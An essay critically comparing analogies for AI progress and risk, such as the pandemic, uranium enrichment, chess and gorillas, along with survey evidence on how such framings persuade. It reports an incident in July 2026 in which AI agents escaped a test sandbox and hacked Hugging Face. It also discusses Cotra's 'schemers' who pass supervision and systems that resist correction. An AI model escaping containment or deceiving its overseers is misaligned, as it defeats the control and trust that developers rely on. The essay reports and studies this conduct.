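Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, compared AI with the Covid-19 pandemic in a September 2025 blog post. He recalled that politicians and journalists had treated a global outbreak as a remote possibility long after the trend made it obvious, and he thought commentators were repeating the mistake with AI. Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur, opened his widely read February 2026 essay "Something Big Is Happening" by asking readers to think back to February 2020. In *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, the blogger benthams says the philosopher Will MacAskill has also used the comparison, and recalls news reports that the virus had infected only 300 people outside China and that it was too soon for alarm.

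All three make the point that a small number does not stay small if it keeps doubling. METR's time horizon has kept doubling so far. Schrittwieser predicted that models would be able to work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and METR's 50% horizon passed eight hours that February, although only on software tasks and at a success rate that would be too low for a human employee.

Epidemics and AI grow for different reasons, however. Each infected person infects others, so an epidemic grows by itself until something stops it. AI has improved because companies spend more every year on chips, data and researchers, and they could stop. The two cases would be much more alike if AI systems did most of the research that improves them. Benthams concedes that the case for continued growth is weaker for AI than for COVID-19.

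Listeners will also assume that AI moves at the pace of the pandemic. Going from 300 cases to a million takes about 11.7 doublings, or 35 days if cases double every three days. At 131 days per doubling, METR's time horizon would take more than four years to grow by the same factor. People who remember how life changed within three weeks in March 2020 may expect something equally abrupt, and conclude after a quiet month that the warning was wrong.

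COVID-19 is also a convenient choice because everyone knows how it turned out. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Ebola could reach 1.4 million cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by the following January if nothing changed. West Africa reported fewer than 30,000 cases in the whole epidemic, largely because people isolated the sick and changed how they buried the dead. A listener can reasonably ask why AI should follow COVID-19 rather than Ebola. The analogy contains no evidence about AI, so the speaker has to provide some to answer that question.

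A fair version of the pandemic analogy might be: "In February 2020, you could learn much more from how fast COVID cases were doubling than from how many there were. AI is similar, except that it doubles in months rather than days, and only while companies keep paying for it."

### The filling lake, and where growth stops

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) describes someone filling Lake Michigan by adding water in amounts that double every 18 months. After 60 years there is almost nothing to see, after 80 years the water is 40 feet deep, and five years later the lake is full. If we treat the lake bed as flat, the water is about a millimetre deep at 60 years and about 12 centimetres deep at 70. The lake is only half full 18 months before it fills.

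The filling lake explains better than the epidemic why a threshold can seem distant until shortly before a system crosses it. But the analogy depends on knowing the lake's volume. A speaker can use it to compare METR's time horizon with a working month, because both are measured in hours, but not to show how close AI systems are to superintelligence, because nobody knows the equivalent volume.

Brookings also retells the story of the chessboard on which each square holds twice as many grains of rice as the one before. Its figure for the last square is more than 18 quadrillion grains, but the correct number is about 9 quintillion, roughly 500 times as many.

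Brookings considers both stories misleading because exponential growth in a finite system has to end, and may end soon. In July 2025 it argued that larger training runs were bringing diminishing returns and that language models no longer showed exponential improvement. That evidence now looks weak, because METR's 50% horizon rose from about three hours in August 2025 to at least 16 hours in early 2026. The general objection is still correct, since chips, electricity and money are limited.

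But the lake is also finite, and growth there stops only when the lake is full. A limit is reassuring only if it lies below the threshold that people care about. The size of the population limited how many people COVID-19 could infect, but hospitals ran out of beds long before infections reached that limit.

Suppose METR's time horizon starts at 16 hours and would double every 131 days if it had no limit, but its growth follows an S-shaped curve and slows as the horizon approaches some maximum. The threshold is a working month of 167 hours.

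| Maximum horizon | After 131 days | After 262 days | Time to reach a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 hours | 64 hours | 15 months |
| 1,000 hours | 31 hours | 61 hours | 16 months |
| 200 hours | 30 hours | 52 hours | 25 months |
| 150 hours | 29 hours | 48 hours | Never |

A maximum of 1,000 hours makes little difference, while a maximum of 150 hours keeps the system from ever reaching the threshold. Yet nearly nine months later, the four cases still differ by only 16 hours, much less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. It can therefore be true both that growth must stop and that it has not slowed, and neither fact shows whether AI will cross the threshold.

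When someone says AI progress can't go on forever, the useful reply is to ask what will stop it and when. An electricity shortage in 2028 would be a reason to expect a limit near a particular level, but the fact that the universe is finite is not.

### Rising water and the passing train

In 1998 Hans Moravec imagined human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic and rote memorisation were in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. The water had covered the lowlands decades before and was reaching the foothills. At that rate, he wrote, it would cover the peaks within another half century, or by about 2048.

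In Moravec's flood analogy, machines overtake people at one ability after another, starting with the abilities that are easiest for machines rather than for people. On his map, theorem proving is well below anything that needs hands, so the map fits the proof of November 2026 better than Wang's single scale of intellectual difficulty does.

Other parts of Moravec's map have been less accurate. He put social interaction as high as physical skill, but language models could hold a conversation long before robots could do housework. If people redraw the map after each surprise, it will fit any result and predict nothing. Anyone who uses it should say in advance which abilities AI still lacks and in what order they expect AI to gain them.

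The rising-water analogy also makes AI progress seem beyond anyone's control, although companies choose whether to train each new system. Because water finds one level, listeners may assume that a system that can do one hard task can do every easier one. GPT-5's uneven abilities show that this is not so.

The writer Tim Urban pictures AI as a train that passes through a station called human-level intelligence without stopping. Nick Bostrom used the same image earlier in *Superintelligence*, where the station is called Humanville. The analogy illustrates that nothing about the human level makes progress slow down there. People on the platform see the train in the distance for a long time before it suddenly passes them.

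The record in games supports the idea that machines don't stop at human level, but the time they spend near it varies. In chess, a program called Mac Hack was beating amateurs in tournaments in 1967, and a computer first beat the world champion in a match 30 years later. In Go, programs went from strong amateur to world champion in about four years. In mathematics, less than two years passed between o3's results on high-school problems and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, although an expert helped with the proof.

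AI might also slow down near the station of human-level ability in some fields, because language models learn much of what they know from human writing. To surpass that writing, they need some other way to find out which answers are better. Games and formal mathematics provide one. But another person usually judges advice on running a school, and that person may not recognise an answer better than their own.

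The image of a train on a single track leaves out how uneven AI abilities are. A more accurate but less memorable image would be dozens of trains on parallel tracks, some far beyond the station and a few that have barely left the depot.

### Enriched uranium

Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to a private company announcing a million tons of 15% enriched uranium. In the post, which thezvi reproduces, he acknowledges that this is not the 90% enriched material used in weapons, but worries that the same production process could soon lead to something far more dangerous.

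A listener who knows nothing about enrichment will probably divide 15 by 90 and conclude that the company is a sixth of the way there. The true figure is close to nine tenths. Natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. An enrichment plant divides this feed into a product with more uranium-235 and waste, called tails, with less. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. For material in which a fraction *x* is uranium-235, they define a value

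V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

and the work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what goes in:

work = *P* · V(*x*ₚ) + *T* · V(*x*ₜ) − *F* · V(*x*f)

With tails of 0.3%, producing one kilogram of 90% uranium takes 218 kilograms of natural uranium and about 193 units of work. If the plant stops at 15%, the same feed yields 6.1 kilograms and takes about 169 units, so the plant has already done about 88% of the work needed to reach 90%.

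| Uranium-235 | Atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235 | Share of the work for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 140 | 0% |
| 5% (typical upper limit for power stations) | 19 | 71% |
| 15% | 5.7 | 88% |
| 20% | 4 | 90% |
| 60% | 0.7 | 98% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 100% |

The middle column shows why. Enrichment consists of removing uranium-238, and most of it has gone by the time the product reaches 15%.

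We can do this calculation for uranium because enrichment has a unit of work and a stated target, but AI has no such unit. METR's hours, Epoch AI's index points and the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues measure different things, and none shows what fraction of the effort is complete. A speaker who says that AI is "at 15%" to mean that it is nearly finished is applying the 88% figure for uranium to AI without evidence that it applies.

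AI also lacks a known critical point. Physicists can calculate how much uranium of a given purity will sustain a chain reaction. The closest equivalent in AI would be the point at which AI systems doing AI research make each doubling of capability faster than the last, but nobody knows where that point is or whether it exists.

Yudkowsky's own argument is about what the enrichment plant can do, rather than the percentage it has reached. The centrifuges that enrich uranium to 15% can also enrich it to 90%, and he expects the methods behind the proof to extend to AI research in the same way. This is established for uranium but disputed for AI, so the analogy makes his position clear but doesn't support it.

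The uranium analogy also implies claims that need separate arguments. People associate 90% enriched uranium with weapons, and governments inspect enrichment plants, so listeners may conclude that AI companies need inspectors. They may be right, but the comparison isn't evidence for it. The quantity is misleading too, since a million tons at 15% would take about 36 million tons of natural uranium, several times the world's known recoverable resources.

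In the same post, Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the canary in the coal mine. A canary is a good warning because the gas that kills it will also kill the miners. The comparison holds only if whatever lets AI prove the hypothesis also makes it dangerous. A machine won at chess without being able to do anything else, although chess had once seemed to be a sign of general intelligence.

Thezvi also quotes Dave Kasten, who compared doubts about AI after the proof to doubting a moon landing while Sputnik was beeping overhead. Sputnik went up in October 1957, and astronauts walked on the moon less than 12 years later. As the analogy suggests, a first success can turn an apparently impossible goal into an engineering project. But in 1969, after the landing, a US government task group proposed sending people to Mars as early as the 1980s, and nobody has gone. A speaker can choose Sputnik,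 like COVID-19, because its outcome supports the argument.

### Analogies for slow progress

Sceptics have their own comparisons, which need the same checks. In the 1960s the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI research, mocked his opponents' idea of progress by saying that the first person to climb a tree could claim to be getting closer to the moon. His point was that a method can bring steady gains and still be unable to reach the goal.

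We know that climbing a tree won't get anyone to the moon because we know how tall trees are and how far away the moon is. For AI, we know neither the limit of present methods nor the distance to superintelligence. If today's methods are like the tree, some necessary ability should not improve, however much others do. Long-term memory storage, at zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, fits this description. On-the-spot reasoning also seemed to fit in 2023, but its score has since risen from 0% to 7% out of a possible 10%. People did eventually reach the moon, by building rockets. Even if LeCun is right that AI needs a different approach, someone could find it soon.

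Aircraft are a stronger comparison because their speeds grew rapidly and then leveled off. The Wright brothers flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, and in 1976 the SR-71, an American spy plane, set a record of 2,193. That is about 6.2 doublings in 73 years, or one every 12 years. If the trend had continued, the record in 2026 would be about 41,000 miles an hour, fast enough to escape Earth's gravity. Instead, the record for jet aircraft has stood for half a century, and airliners are no faster than the Boeing 707 was in 1958.

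The trend ended because drag rises sharply near the speed of sound, faster aircraft burn more fuel, sonic booms annoy people on the ground, and few passengers would pay enough to make up for these drawbacks. AI progress could end similarly if each improvement came to cost more than customers would pay for it. AI companies' rapidly growing revenue suggests that this has not happened yet. Unlike a faster aeroplane, a better AI system might help engineers design the next one.

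Aircraft speeds levelled off, but the level they reached matters just as much. By 1958 aircraft were already much faster than any ship, train or bird. Someone who predicted in 1910 that the growth could not last would have been right, but investing in ocean liners would still have been a mistake.

Self-driving cars fit a narrower claim, that an impressive demonstration can come many years before a dependable product. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the next year, but it did not. Waymo, which grew out of a Google project begun in 2009, opened a driverless service to the public in part of Arizona in 2020 and was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week by spring 2025. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's computer vision work, told Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that each additional nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, had taken about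 the same amount of work.

The curve METR fits to its results implies something similar. For a model whose 50% horizon is *H* hours, the simplified version used above for Mythos Preview gives a success rate of *H* / (*H* + *t*) on tasks of *t* hours. A 90% success rate requires a horizon 9 times as long as the task, 99% requires 99 times, and 99.9% requires 999 times. Each additional nine therefore takes between 3.3 and 3.5 doublings of the horizon. At 131 days per doubling, each would take 14 or 15 months, if the curve keeps its shape at success rates METR does not measure.

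This relation holds for work where every failure has serious consequences, such as driving or running a payroll, but not where failure does little harm and success is easy to recognise, as in formal mathematics and many experiments on small models.

Self-driving cars are a better guide to when hospitals and banks will hand over their work to AI than to when AI can do AI research. Listeners may also remember only that the cars were late and conclude that AI will never do what was promised, even though people in several American cities can now order a ride in a driverless car.

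## Analogies for being surpassed by a more capable system

Someone who accepts that AI is improving quickly may still be unable to picture what a system more intelligent than people would do. Trippenbach and colleagues count this among the barriers to warnings about extinction, because listeners have nothing in their own lives to compare it with. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports the reasons Americans gave for disagreeing with such a warning. A better chart of AI progress would not have answered the respondent who didn't see why people could not just shut the computer off, or the one who asked how AI could do anything of the kind "without a physical body".

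People who think superintelligence would be dangerous usually describe being surpassed by it with an analogy about a weaker party and a stronger one. These analogies can explain what crossing the threshold might mean, but they provide no evidence about when AI will cross it.

### Gorillas, aliens and a tiger cub

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line leading to humans. Gorillas now survive only where people let them. Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether people could keep control of their own future if they shared the world with much more intelligent machines. A picture caption in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* raises a similar question about whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans.

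The gorilla analogy shows how a less capable species can depend on the decisions of a more capable one, even one that means it no harm. Gorillas have no say when people clear forests for farms and mines, nor did they have any in the decision to protect mountain gorillas, whose numbers have recovered to about a thousand as a result.

However, the gorilla analogy also suggests that AI systems would compete with people as a rival species would. Humans need land and food and want children, but an AI system has no such drives unless its training produces something similar. Developers can also test their models and reject the dangerous ones, which gorillas could not do with early humans. And intelligence alone did not endanger gorillas. People with brains like ours lived for tens of thousands of years before farming, guns and population growth made them a threat. The analogy therefore fits a whole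 economy of AI systems better than a single highly intelligent one.

Russell's other comparison, in the same book, is about preparation. As TIME's *Stuart Russell* retells it, a superior alien civilisation emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office. Most listeners will agree that people should start preparing at once, even with decades to go.

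Russell's aliens give a date for their arrival, though, and he doesn't think anyone can do that for superintelligent AI. *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review by the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, quotes Russell calling its arrival "inherently unpredictable" and giving his own timeline as about 80 years, longer than a typical AI researcher's. The aliens are also coming whatever people do, while AI companies could decide not to build the system. The story can become more hostile when retold, as in Campanella (2024), which compares the worst case to an alien invasion, whereas Russell's aliens only announce a visit.

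Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, compares people today to the owner of a "really cute tiger cub". In CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, he says the owner should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. One person told Rethink Priorities that superintelligence could not be close because Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message. Hinton's analogy is a good reply, because a young animal's weakness doesn't indicate how strong it will be as an adult.

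Hinton compares AI to a tiger cub. Every healthy tiger cub grows into a predator within a few years, but Hinton is much less sure about AI. He puts the chance that it takes over at 10% to 20% and calls this a "wild guess", according to Fortune's *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. The analogy would match his estimate if the owner didn't know the cub's species and there were a 10% to 20% chance that it was a tiger. Tigers also have a hunting instinct, so listeners may conclude that AI is dangerous only if it wants to kill.

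In August 2025 Hinton offered a more hopeful comparison, which Fortune (2025) reported. He suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts, because a mother and her baby are the one case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. The case shows that such control is possible, but evolution produced maternal care over millions of years, and nobody knows how to train an AI system to have an equivalent. A baby also influences only some of what its mother does, such as when she gets up at night, and has no say in larger decisions such as where the family lives.

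### The chess opponent

Listeners often ask exactly how an AI system would defeat people, and take a vague answer as a sign that it couldn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky replies to this with a chess example in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), where he imagines Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to predict either man's moves. If he could always predict Kasparov's, he could play as well as Kasparov. But he can still predict that Kasparov will probably win.

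Chess ratings make this kind of prediction precise. In the Elo system, a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected points in 100 games | Weaker player's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 64 | 36 |
| 200 | 76 | 24 |
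| 400 | 91 | 9 |
| 800 | 99 | 1 |

Kasparov's highest rating was 2851. If Mr. G is rated 2550, the gap is about 300 points, and Kasparov should score about 85 points in 100 games. He would almost certainly win a long match, but a draw in a single game would not be surprising. The gap between the best human players and the best chess programs is much larger, perhaps 700 points, although the programs' ratings come mostly from games against each other. With a 700-point gap, the human would score about two points in 100 games, probably all from draws.

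A commenter in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the post, objected that predicting a result without the steps is nothing special. Anyone can predict that about half of a thousand coin tosses will be heads without being able to predict any single toss. But a coin doesn't respond to what anyone does, whereas Kasparov changes his attack if Mr. G finds a better defence. The prediction about the winner therefore still holds after changes that would make any list of Kasparov's predicted moves useless.

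It is less clear whether the world resembles chess. Chess has two players with opposite aims who both see the whole board, and its rules never change. A chess rating is informative because it summarises many earlier games of the same kind. No such rating exists for the ability to take over a country, and no formula converts a mathematics test score into one.

Some contests also leave little room for skill. In noughts and crosses, a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful ten-year-old. Outside games, events depend on luck, hidden information and experiments that take time. A more intelligent forecaster can't predict the weather for a particular afternoon a year from now, because tiny measurement errors grow too fast.

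The weaker side might also get help. Kasparov beat the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess in 1998. A month later, they drew a match 3–3 when both could consult a computer. Kasparov wrote, in a passage quoted by Bottle Rocket Science (2010), that the machine had nullified his advantage in calculating tactics. Ten games are too few to rule out luck, but people facing a superintelligence might likewise have help from other AI systems, if they could trust them.

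A head start may help less than expected. In 2016 the chess program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, and gave him a head start in each, such as an extra pawn. Three games were draws and Komodo won the fourth. People would start with a far greater advantage over AI, since they own the computers and the power stations, but nobody knows how much intelligence would make up for that.

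Loose rules can also favour the more capable side, which may find moves that the other never thought to forbid. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment got out and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The chess example suggests that being unable to name the winning move is no evidence that there isn't one. Kasparov was trying to win, though, and the example doesn't show that an AI system would try to defeat people. A speaker could say, "I can't tell you how a chess champion would beat me, only that she would. If an AI ever worked against us and were much better than us at planning, I'd expect the same problem, though life involves more luck than chess."

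### From the village idiot to Einstein

In *My Childhood Role Model* (May 2008), Yudkowsky draws the range of intelligence as people tend to imagine it, a line from "Village Idiot" to "Einstein". He then draws a longer line on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left-hand end, with the two humans close together and plenty of room to their right.

The drawing is an argument against assuming that an AI system at human level is near the top of the scale. It also suggests that a system could go from below the dullest person to above the cleverest in a short time. But chess programs took about three decades to go from amateur level to world champion, even though those levels would be almost at the same point on Yudkowsky's second line.

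Yudkowsky recalls that when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw his diagram, which puts Einstein close to the village idiot, Hofstadter thought Einstein should be far off to the right. A commenter, bob unwin9, argues that they could both be right, depending on which ability is compared. Einstein and the village idiot both learned their native languages without effort as children, and both could guess what other people believed and wanted, so in these abilities they are close together and far ahead of a chimpanzee. In theoretical physics, the village idiot and the chimpanzee are both at zero, and Einstein is far ahead of them.

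The distances on the line depend on which ability one measures, and the line has no units. A commenter at Overcoming Bias rejected the idea that intelligence is a single quantity. Alexandr Wang's argument from the Riemann hypothesis has the same weakness as the drawing. A speaker who uses the drawing should label it with one ability, such as multiplying large numbers, at which machines have surpassed every human.

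*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* separates the question of how much more capable than people AI could become from the question of how much time and money that would take. The drawing makes the two easy to confuse. The empty space on its right illustrates one answer to the first question, and a listener who takes it as an answer to the second will think superintelligence is closer than the drawing justifies.

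### The child employer and the country of geniuses

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra asked readers to imagine an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child has no trusted adult to help, and chooses by interviewing the candidates and watching them work. Some candidates are "saints" who want to help. Others are "sycophants", who will do whatever pleases the child in the short term, or "schemers", who want the company for themselves.

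All three kinds of candidate can give the child the same answers. If schemers pass the trial as often as saints do, the child can't tell from a pass which kind they have hired. Developers face a version of this problem because training rewards a model's behavior, and a model could behave well for several reasons.

Of these analogies, Cotra's best describes why a more capable system is hard to supervise, and it casts people as employers rather than prey. But adult candidates arrive with ambitions from their earlier lives, so the story assumes that scheming is one of the likely outcomes. Researchers disagree about whether training produces schemers. The child doing the hiring is also more helpless than a developer, who can repeat a test ten thousand times, examine the model's internal workings, and use one model to check another.

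In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", an image that is mostly about quantity. Soares and Yudkowsky, in *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, quote his definition, in which each system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming and mathematics. Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026. His essay adds that millions of copies could run at once, each working perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a person.

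People rarely consider that an AI system can be copied, because nobody can copy an employee. Once a company has trained one very capable system, it can run as many copies as it has chips for. The comparison group in a definition of superintelligence therefore matters, since one system at the level of a Nobel laureate would not greatly outperform all humans, but a million fast ones working together might.

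Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" suggests a government, borders, shared interests and perhaps an army, but millions of copies of a model might work on unrelated tasks for different customers and have no common purpose. "Genius" suggests someone who can also manage everyday life, whereas real systems have very uneven abilities. Even a country of geniuses would have to wait for experiments. Amodei acknowledges this, listing the speed of the outside world, missing data and human institutions among the limits on his imagined researchers, but speakers who borrow the phrase usually leave this out.

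### Nuclear war and pandemics

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that preventing human extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside" other large dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Many AI researchers and company leaders signed it. The comparison is about how much attention the risk deserves, and the statement gives no probability, date or mechanism.

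Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. In its follow-up survey, 36% of those who disagreed said that other problems mattered more, and many of them objected to the comparison. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". About 22% said that AI was not a threat yet, and some people gave both reasons. Rethink Priorities points out that people may take "alongside" to mean that AI is as important as nuclear war, that it is roughly the same kind of risk, or only that governments should include it among their priorities. Someone who rejects the first reading might accept the third.

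Comparing AI to nuclear weapons and comparing it to pandemics suggest different remedies. Governments limit nuclear weapons by controlling rare materials and inspecting a small number of sites. They fight pandemics with monitoring, vaccines and quarantine. AI resembles nuclear weapons in that few organisations can afford to train the most capable systems, but anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it, which is impossible with a warhead. Neither a bomb nor a virus makes plans, so neither comparison helps a listener imagine being surpassed by a more capable system.

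Some critics suspect the motives behind the nuclear comparison. Making Science Public (2024) quotes one who expects regulation modelled on nuclear weapons controls to protect technology companies from competition without preventing anyone from building powerful AI. This argument about policy could be right even if the risk is as large as the signatories think.

### The parables in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

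*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, relies heavily on parables and comparisons. In one of them, natural selection gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy, and people went on to invent sweeteners with no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to go wrong in a similar way, with developers rewarding one thing and getting a system that pursues another.

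Some reviewers disliked this way of arguing. Clara Collier, in the magazine *Asterisk*, complained that some of the examples did not quite make sense. The philosopher Will MacAskill objected to the comparison with evolution. He argued that AI developers are trying to build systems that will keep pursuing their intended goals in new surroundings, whereas evolution had no such aim for the creatures it produced.

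In the book, Soares and Yudkowsky answer this kind of objection by arguing that testing weak systems cannot settle how a system will behave once it is strong enough to resist correction, and that people may not get a second attempt. On the book's website, they also reply to readers who think the warning is about today's chatbots. Soares and Yudkowsky say they are worried about future systems, had worked on the problem for decades before ChatGPT, and don't know whether the threshold is close or a decade away.

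The reply about chatbots is clear and useful because it separates how dangerous superintelligence would be from how near it is. The reply about testing doesn't resolve MacAskill's disagreement, because whether good behaviour in weaker systems carries over to stronger ones depends on how training works, which can't be settled with another parable.

### Tools, electricity and institutions

The simplest comparison made by people who find these warnings exaggerated is that AI is a tool. A person decides to use it and is responsible for the result. This is a fairly good description of a chatbot that drafts a letter, but the Hugging Face incident showed that it is a poor description of agents that work for hours and choose their own steps.

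The computer scientist Andrew Ng called AI "the new electricity", meaning a technology that would change almost every industry. Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity to explain why such changes take decades. The comparison is useful for explaining adoption, but it doesn't cover the possibility of AI surpassing people, because electricity never became better than engineers at designing power stations. A listener who accepts the comparison also accepts, without hearing an argument, that AI will remain a resource for people to use.

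In 2025 Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans described large AI models in *Science* as "cultural and social technologies". They compared the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. On this view, asking whether a language model is smarter than a person is a bit like asking whether a library is. The comparison fits a model that answers questions from what people have written better than it fits the Riemann proof, which no library contained.

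The comparison with institutions is stronger because people have long lived with institutions that no one fully understands. A market sets millions of prices without anyone knowing all the reasons, and a large company can do things that no employee could do alone. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists the counterargument that anyone who claims greater competence leads to control over everyone else has to explain why corporations have not already taken over.

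Russell uses the same example as a warning. According to the World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*, he mentioned a description of corporations as "profit-maximising algorithms" and said it was silly to blame corporations, because people wrote the rules. Both sides can use the analogy because institutions have been partly controllable. This is partly because their members can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or resign. A company run by AI systems might lack that check.

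The choice among these analogies affects laws as well as opinions. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies, including several of those above, and noted what each one emphasises to policymakers.

| AI compared with | What the comparison emphasises |
|---|---|
| A tool | Reliability and engineering |
| Electricity, fire or the internal combustion engine | Widespread use, effects on industry and inequality |
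| Markets and bureaucracies | Bias, and whether the system serves the people it acts for |
| Nuclear weapons | Geopolitics, races between states, proliferation |
| An alien | Incomprehensibility and deception |

Maas gives the example of autonomous weapons, which lawyers have compared with ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war. Each comparison leads to a different conclusion about whether such weapons are legal. He warns that choosing one analogy hides the other available ones, and that an analogy can miss an important feature of the technology or imply one it doesn't have.

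He also thinks that an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. This is reasonable for a lawyer deciding which rules to extend to a new machine, but too generous when a speaker uses an analogy to support a prediction. If "AI is electricity" implies that AI will never do an engineer's job better than the engineer, events can prove the analogy wrong.

### What experiments have tested

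Nobody appears to have run a controlled experiment on how lay readers respond to the analogies of the alien email, the tiger cub, the chess opponent, the Einstein scale, the child employer or the country of geniuses. The analogies' popularity among people who already worry about AI is not evidence that they help anyone else.

Of these analogies, the gorilla problem has come closest to being tested. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, about 500 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or severe loss of power, before and after reading one of 11 texts. One text made the "second species" argument, which has the same structure as the gorilla problem. Across all the texts, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. Arguments about people losing control of ordinary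 human processes, such as the making of very destructive tools, raised estimates the most, and the second-species argument ranked below them.

That ranking is weak evidence. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy", and with 500 people divided among 11 texts, each text had about 45 readers. Readers ranked a dummy argument, that AI might contribute a lot to music production, as the third most compelling. In an earlier round, each argument came with counterarguments, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. A speaker who explains where an analogy fails should therefore expect it to persuade less, which is acceptable if the aim is to give listeners accurate beliefs.

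There is better evidence that describing AI in human terms makes little immediate difference. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 718 Americans read articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half the articles used human terms, such as how the models "think", while the other half used phrases such as "the mechanisms behind them". The two versions had much the same effect on answers to nearly every question, including who is to blame for harm and whether people could lose control of AI. The experiment covered only a single reading session, and years of hearing that AI "thinks" and "wants" could have a larger effect.

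Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risk, one of which compared the power of AI to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The results on losing control were inconclusive. Hou and colleagues did not test the articles without the nuclear comparison, so its separate effect is unknown.

The experiment in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* found more support for AI among Americans who read about it as "social progress" than among those who read about it as a "Pandora's box". Pictures, including menacing AIs from films, had no effect by themselves. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes interviews in which people responded to comparisons of AI to an amplifier, steroids, a credit score and a rigged game. These comparisons all concerned bias, so they have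 little bearing on superintelligence. The institute also found that defining AI in one sentence as a process for finding patterns in data made people less likely to think of it as conscious.

The FrameWorks Institute advises communicators to distinguish AI from human intelligence and to emphasise the people who design and run it, because this helps the public see that it can influence AI. Analogies to gorillas, aliens and tigers draw attention away from those people, since none of these creatures has a designer. A speaker who uses one of these analogies can add a sentence about the companies that decide what to build.

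If a speaker offers no comparison, listeners may think of a film. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran in July and August 2026. In the second round, participants heard an account of the Hugging Face incident, which was new to most of them, and several brought up *Terminator*, *I, Robot* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The script had mentioned Hollywood, which may have prompted them. Engagious also reports that participants in the first round treated catastrophic risks as conjecture, while those in the second found them plausible. Focus groups are too small to measure such an effect, and the firm had changed other parts of the script too. But for someone who can't imagine how a computer program could cause trouble without a body, a real case in which one did is a more direct answer than the gorilla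 analogy.

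## Stating dates, uncertainty and the risk of false alarms

Listeners will want to know when a superintelligent system might arrive. The available evidence suggests that speakers who want people to act gain little by giving the earliest date they can defend. If that date passes uneventfully, the next warning can be harder to believe.

### Whether an earlier date changes minds

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran a survey experiment with 2,440 US adults to test how forecast dates affect people's views. Three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and that it could replace people in jobs from software engineering to nursing. A control group got no date. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, rated their worry about losing work, and gave their views on policies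 such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

Earlier dates generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for any of the policies, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups given dates, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no change in policy preferences.

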